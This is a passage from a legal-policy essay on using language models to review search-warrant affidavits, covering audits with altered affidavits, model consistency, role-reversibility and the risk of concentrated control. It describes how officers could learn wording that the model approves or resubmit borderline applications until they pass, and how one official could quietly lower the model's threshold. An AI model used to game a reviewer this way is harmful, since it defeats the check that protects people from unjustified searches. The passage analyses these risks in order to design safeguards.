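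They partly solved the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Cases were assigned to judges almost at random, so both groups saw similar defendants. They could therefore compare the people whom only the strict judges jailed with people whom the lenient judges released. The comparison suggested that strict judges often jailed low-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. In a simulation that relied partly on estimates of unseen outcomes, the algorithm could have jailed about 42 percent fewer people without an increase in missed court dates.

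The same method could work for warrants. A court might randomly assign applications to a lenient or a strict setting of the model, provided both were reasonable readings of probable cause. Suppose each setting reviews 1,000 applications. The lenient setting grants 980, of which 784 lead to successful searches, and the strict setting grants 930, of which 769 do. The 50 additional searches produced only 15 additional finds, a success rate of 30 percent. This suggests that the strict setting was refusing mostly fruitless searches.

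But auditors would still know nothing about the 20 applications that both settings refused. The method would also be hard to use on human judges in Utah, because officers there sometimes wait for a favorable judge, which makes the assignment of judges less random. Some people would also object to making anyone's privacy depend on a lottery, although it already depends on which judge is on call.

The success rate would be an incomplete measure even if auditors could observe every outcome, because a search can succeed without adequate grounds, as in Burbank. A model trained on successful searches might therefore learn to approve weak affidavits about the kinds of people who often turn out to have drugs.

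### Testing the model with altered affidavits

Comparing the model with human judges would avoid that problem but create another. According to *Unwarranted Warrants?*, Utah judges approved 93 percent of first submissions, so a program that approved everything would agree with them 93 percent of the time.

A more informative test would use altered affidavits, much as the experiments with judges used altered cases. Auditors could take a sound affidavit, remove the only fact that connects the crime to the suspect's home or make the informant's report a year old, and check that the model refuses the warrant. They could also change facts that should not matter, such as the suspect's name, and check that the decision stays the same. As in a controlled test for drug dogs, the auditors would know the right answer for each pair, at least when the defect was clear.

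Auditors could also submit the same affidavit to a language model many times to check whether its decision changes, which they can't do with a judge who remembers the first reading. The model might prove inconsistent. When Posner and Saran repeated their war crimes experiment with the same settings, 24 of GPT-4o's 100 decisions changed, although the overall pattern didn't. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) found that some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the legal questions in their test, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. GPT-5's 200 correct answers suggest that newer models may be much more consistent, at least when the answer is fairly clear.

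Human judges vary too. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences given by 123 retired judges and by three companies' models in two fictional cases. The models' sentences varied significantly less. In the bail study, Kleinberg and colleagues built a program that predicted what a judge would normally do with each defendant, and it made better decisions than the judges, probably because it left out the influence of moods and striking but unimportant details. A model that merely imitated magistrates could improve on them in the same way, but it would also copy any mistakes that most of them share.

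### Officers who learn what passes

Anyone who regularly applies for warrants learns what a reviewer tends to approve, but human judges differ in their habits. If one program reviewed every application in a state, a phrase that worked once would probably work throughout the state.

Stanly County's Your Honor program shows how officers could learn which wording passes. It checks whether the facts support each item the officer wants to seize, and the officer can add to the draft until the lights turn green. This is useful when the officer adds a true fact that was missing. The program's drafting tool also leaves gaps visible instead of inventing a drug purchase or an address. But an officer could use the same lights to discover that "I observed furtive movements" passes where "he looked around" doesn't. A *Franks* hearing would not help, since neither phrase need be a lie.

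Inconsistency would make this easier. If a borderline application has a 30 percent chance of approval each time, and the attempts are independent, an officer who submits it three times has about a 66 percent chance of getting the warrant. A court could prevent this by keeping every version and treating a refusal as final unless the officer adds new facts.

Auditors could look for phrases that become more common after the model begins to reward them, then compare the affidavits that use them with body camera recordings. They could also keep their test affidavits secret, so that nobody could adjust the model or the officers' templates to pass the test. A human magistrate can instead call the officer and ask what "furtive" meant. A model could send the same question, but the officer could have another program write the answer.

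### Judges who can be judged

Some objections would apply even to a reviewer that passed every test. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who imagined the Contraband Detector, and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should be exposed to judgment themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. Unlike software, a judge lives under the same law as everyone else and has something to lose, since police might one day ask another judge for permission to search that judge's home.

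Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, would keep some decisions in human hands on principle, even if machines became better by every practical measure. Drawing on philosophers from Anaximander to Seneca, they argue that judges who are vulnerable to judgment are more able to show mercy. They think that a humane legal system needs mercy and that no machine could provide it, even in principle.

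Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role-reversibility is valuable because of the aims it serves. Human judges may need it to achieve those aims, but AI judges might achieve them in some other way. For example, one reason to subject judges to their own rules is that people who are exempt may become careless or favor themselves. This reason may not apply to a program, because it has no privileges to protect.

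This reply is more persuasive about the program than about the officials who decide how much suspicion is enough. Those officials can still be careless with other people's homes. They could be subject to the rules they set, as legislators are, but an official who adjusts a threshold for a whole state never has to consider the search of a particular family's home. If considering that is what makes judges careful, much of the benefit is lost. If role-reversibility matters for its own sake, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez think, better results would not answer their objection.

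The argument about mercy applies to warrants only in part. Mercy usually means sparing someone a punishment they deserve, but a warrant is not a conviction, and the person searched may have done nothing wrong. The federal rule that magistrate judges must issue a warrant if there is probable cause also leaves little room for leniency. Magistrates have more discretion over how the police search. A magistrate who reads that a dying parent lives in the house might refuse to allow a search at night. Legislators could write a rule for dying parents, and a language model might recognize similar cases that they hadn't listed. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could answer that this would only be a good imitation of mercy, but the family would still be spared a night search.

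Role-reversibility fits warrants better than mercy does, because people who obey the law can still be searched. The Virginia magistrate who approved the geofence in *Chatrie* could have been at the church inside it on the afternoon of the robbery. But some judges face less risk than the people they judge. A judge who lives in a quiet suburb can approve no-knock raids with little fear of experiencing one. Role-reversibility therefore probably gives the least protection to the people whom police search most.

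### Standard rules and unusual cases

Re and Solow-Niederman examine how automated judging could change what people expect from courts. They distinguish equitable justice, which relies on a judge's moral discretion, from codified justice, which favors standard rules. AI judges would be efficient and at least appear impartial, so they would encourage a shift towards codified justice. That shift would then make it easier to use more AI judges.

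Warrant applications are already becoming more standardized. Utah officers choose from templates, and Stanly County's program offers standard lists of items to seize, which makes applications easier for software to read. Reviewing them with software will in turn favor standard forms. This could partly undo *Gates* by bringing back the kind of rigid test that the Supreme Court abandoned in that case. It could happen without a change in state law, because officers would learn which boxes to fill to get the model's approval.

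Replacing the judge with a language model might be an improvement for blood tests in drunk-driving cases. The facts are similar each time, and the outcome probably shouldn't depend on which judge is on call. The risk is greater for a search like the one in Marion, Kansas, where the important fact was that the target was a newspaper. A good model would probably identify that fact as important, but a standard form might not have a place to record it.

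Re and Solow-Niederman also worry that automated courts would be harder to understand and would leave people alienated and disillusioned. Today, someone whose home the police search in error can be angry with a named judge, who may have to face voters or a disciplinary panel. If a model made the decision, the judge could blame the company that supplied it, and the company could say that the court chose the settings. Re and Solow-Niederman think the most promising response is for government to play a larger role in shaping the market for AI justice. For warrants, that could mean that courts own the model, publish its instructions and refuse contracts that keep the test results secret. This would also give government more control over the reviewer, which some people would consider the greater danger.

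### Fewer people who can refuse

*Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that AI surveillance and policing weaken the checks on executive power and concentrate that power in fewer hands. A government that wants to search its critics' homes normally needs many people to cooperate. An officer has to swear to the grounds for a warrant, a judge has to sign it, and other officers have to carry out the search. Any of them can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. As software takes over these jobs, fewer people are in a position to refuse.

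The risk is greater when a model replaces the reviewing judge than when it only assists one. A governor who wanted easier warrants from human judges would have to persuade or replace many of them, and some would complain in public. If a single model reviewed every application, one person with access to its instructions could lower the standard for the whole state in an afternoon. The usual measures might not reveal the change, because a rise in the approval rate from 98 to 99 percent would attract little attention, even if all the additional warrants targeted journalists.

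A defender of automation could say that software is also harder to intimidate. It has no career to lose, so political attacks like those on Judge Baer would not affect it. If the court locked the settings, recorded every change and let outsiders test the model, an attempt to weaken it might be easier to prove than quiet pressure on a judge. These safeguards would help a good deal against a dishonest official acting alone, but less against a government that controlled the court's technical staff, because it could replace the people who control access to the system.

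*Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* proposes that courts deciding whether AI policing is reasonable consider whether a human takes part in an enforcement encounter and whether civilians have meaningful oversight of the program. For warrants, this would favor letting software reject or flag an application but letting only a person approve one. That person would need time to read the application and the freedom to refuse it. A judge who approved the model's recommendations in 43 seconds would be taking part, but would do little to stop a government from misusing the system.
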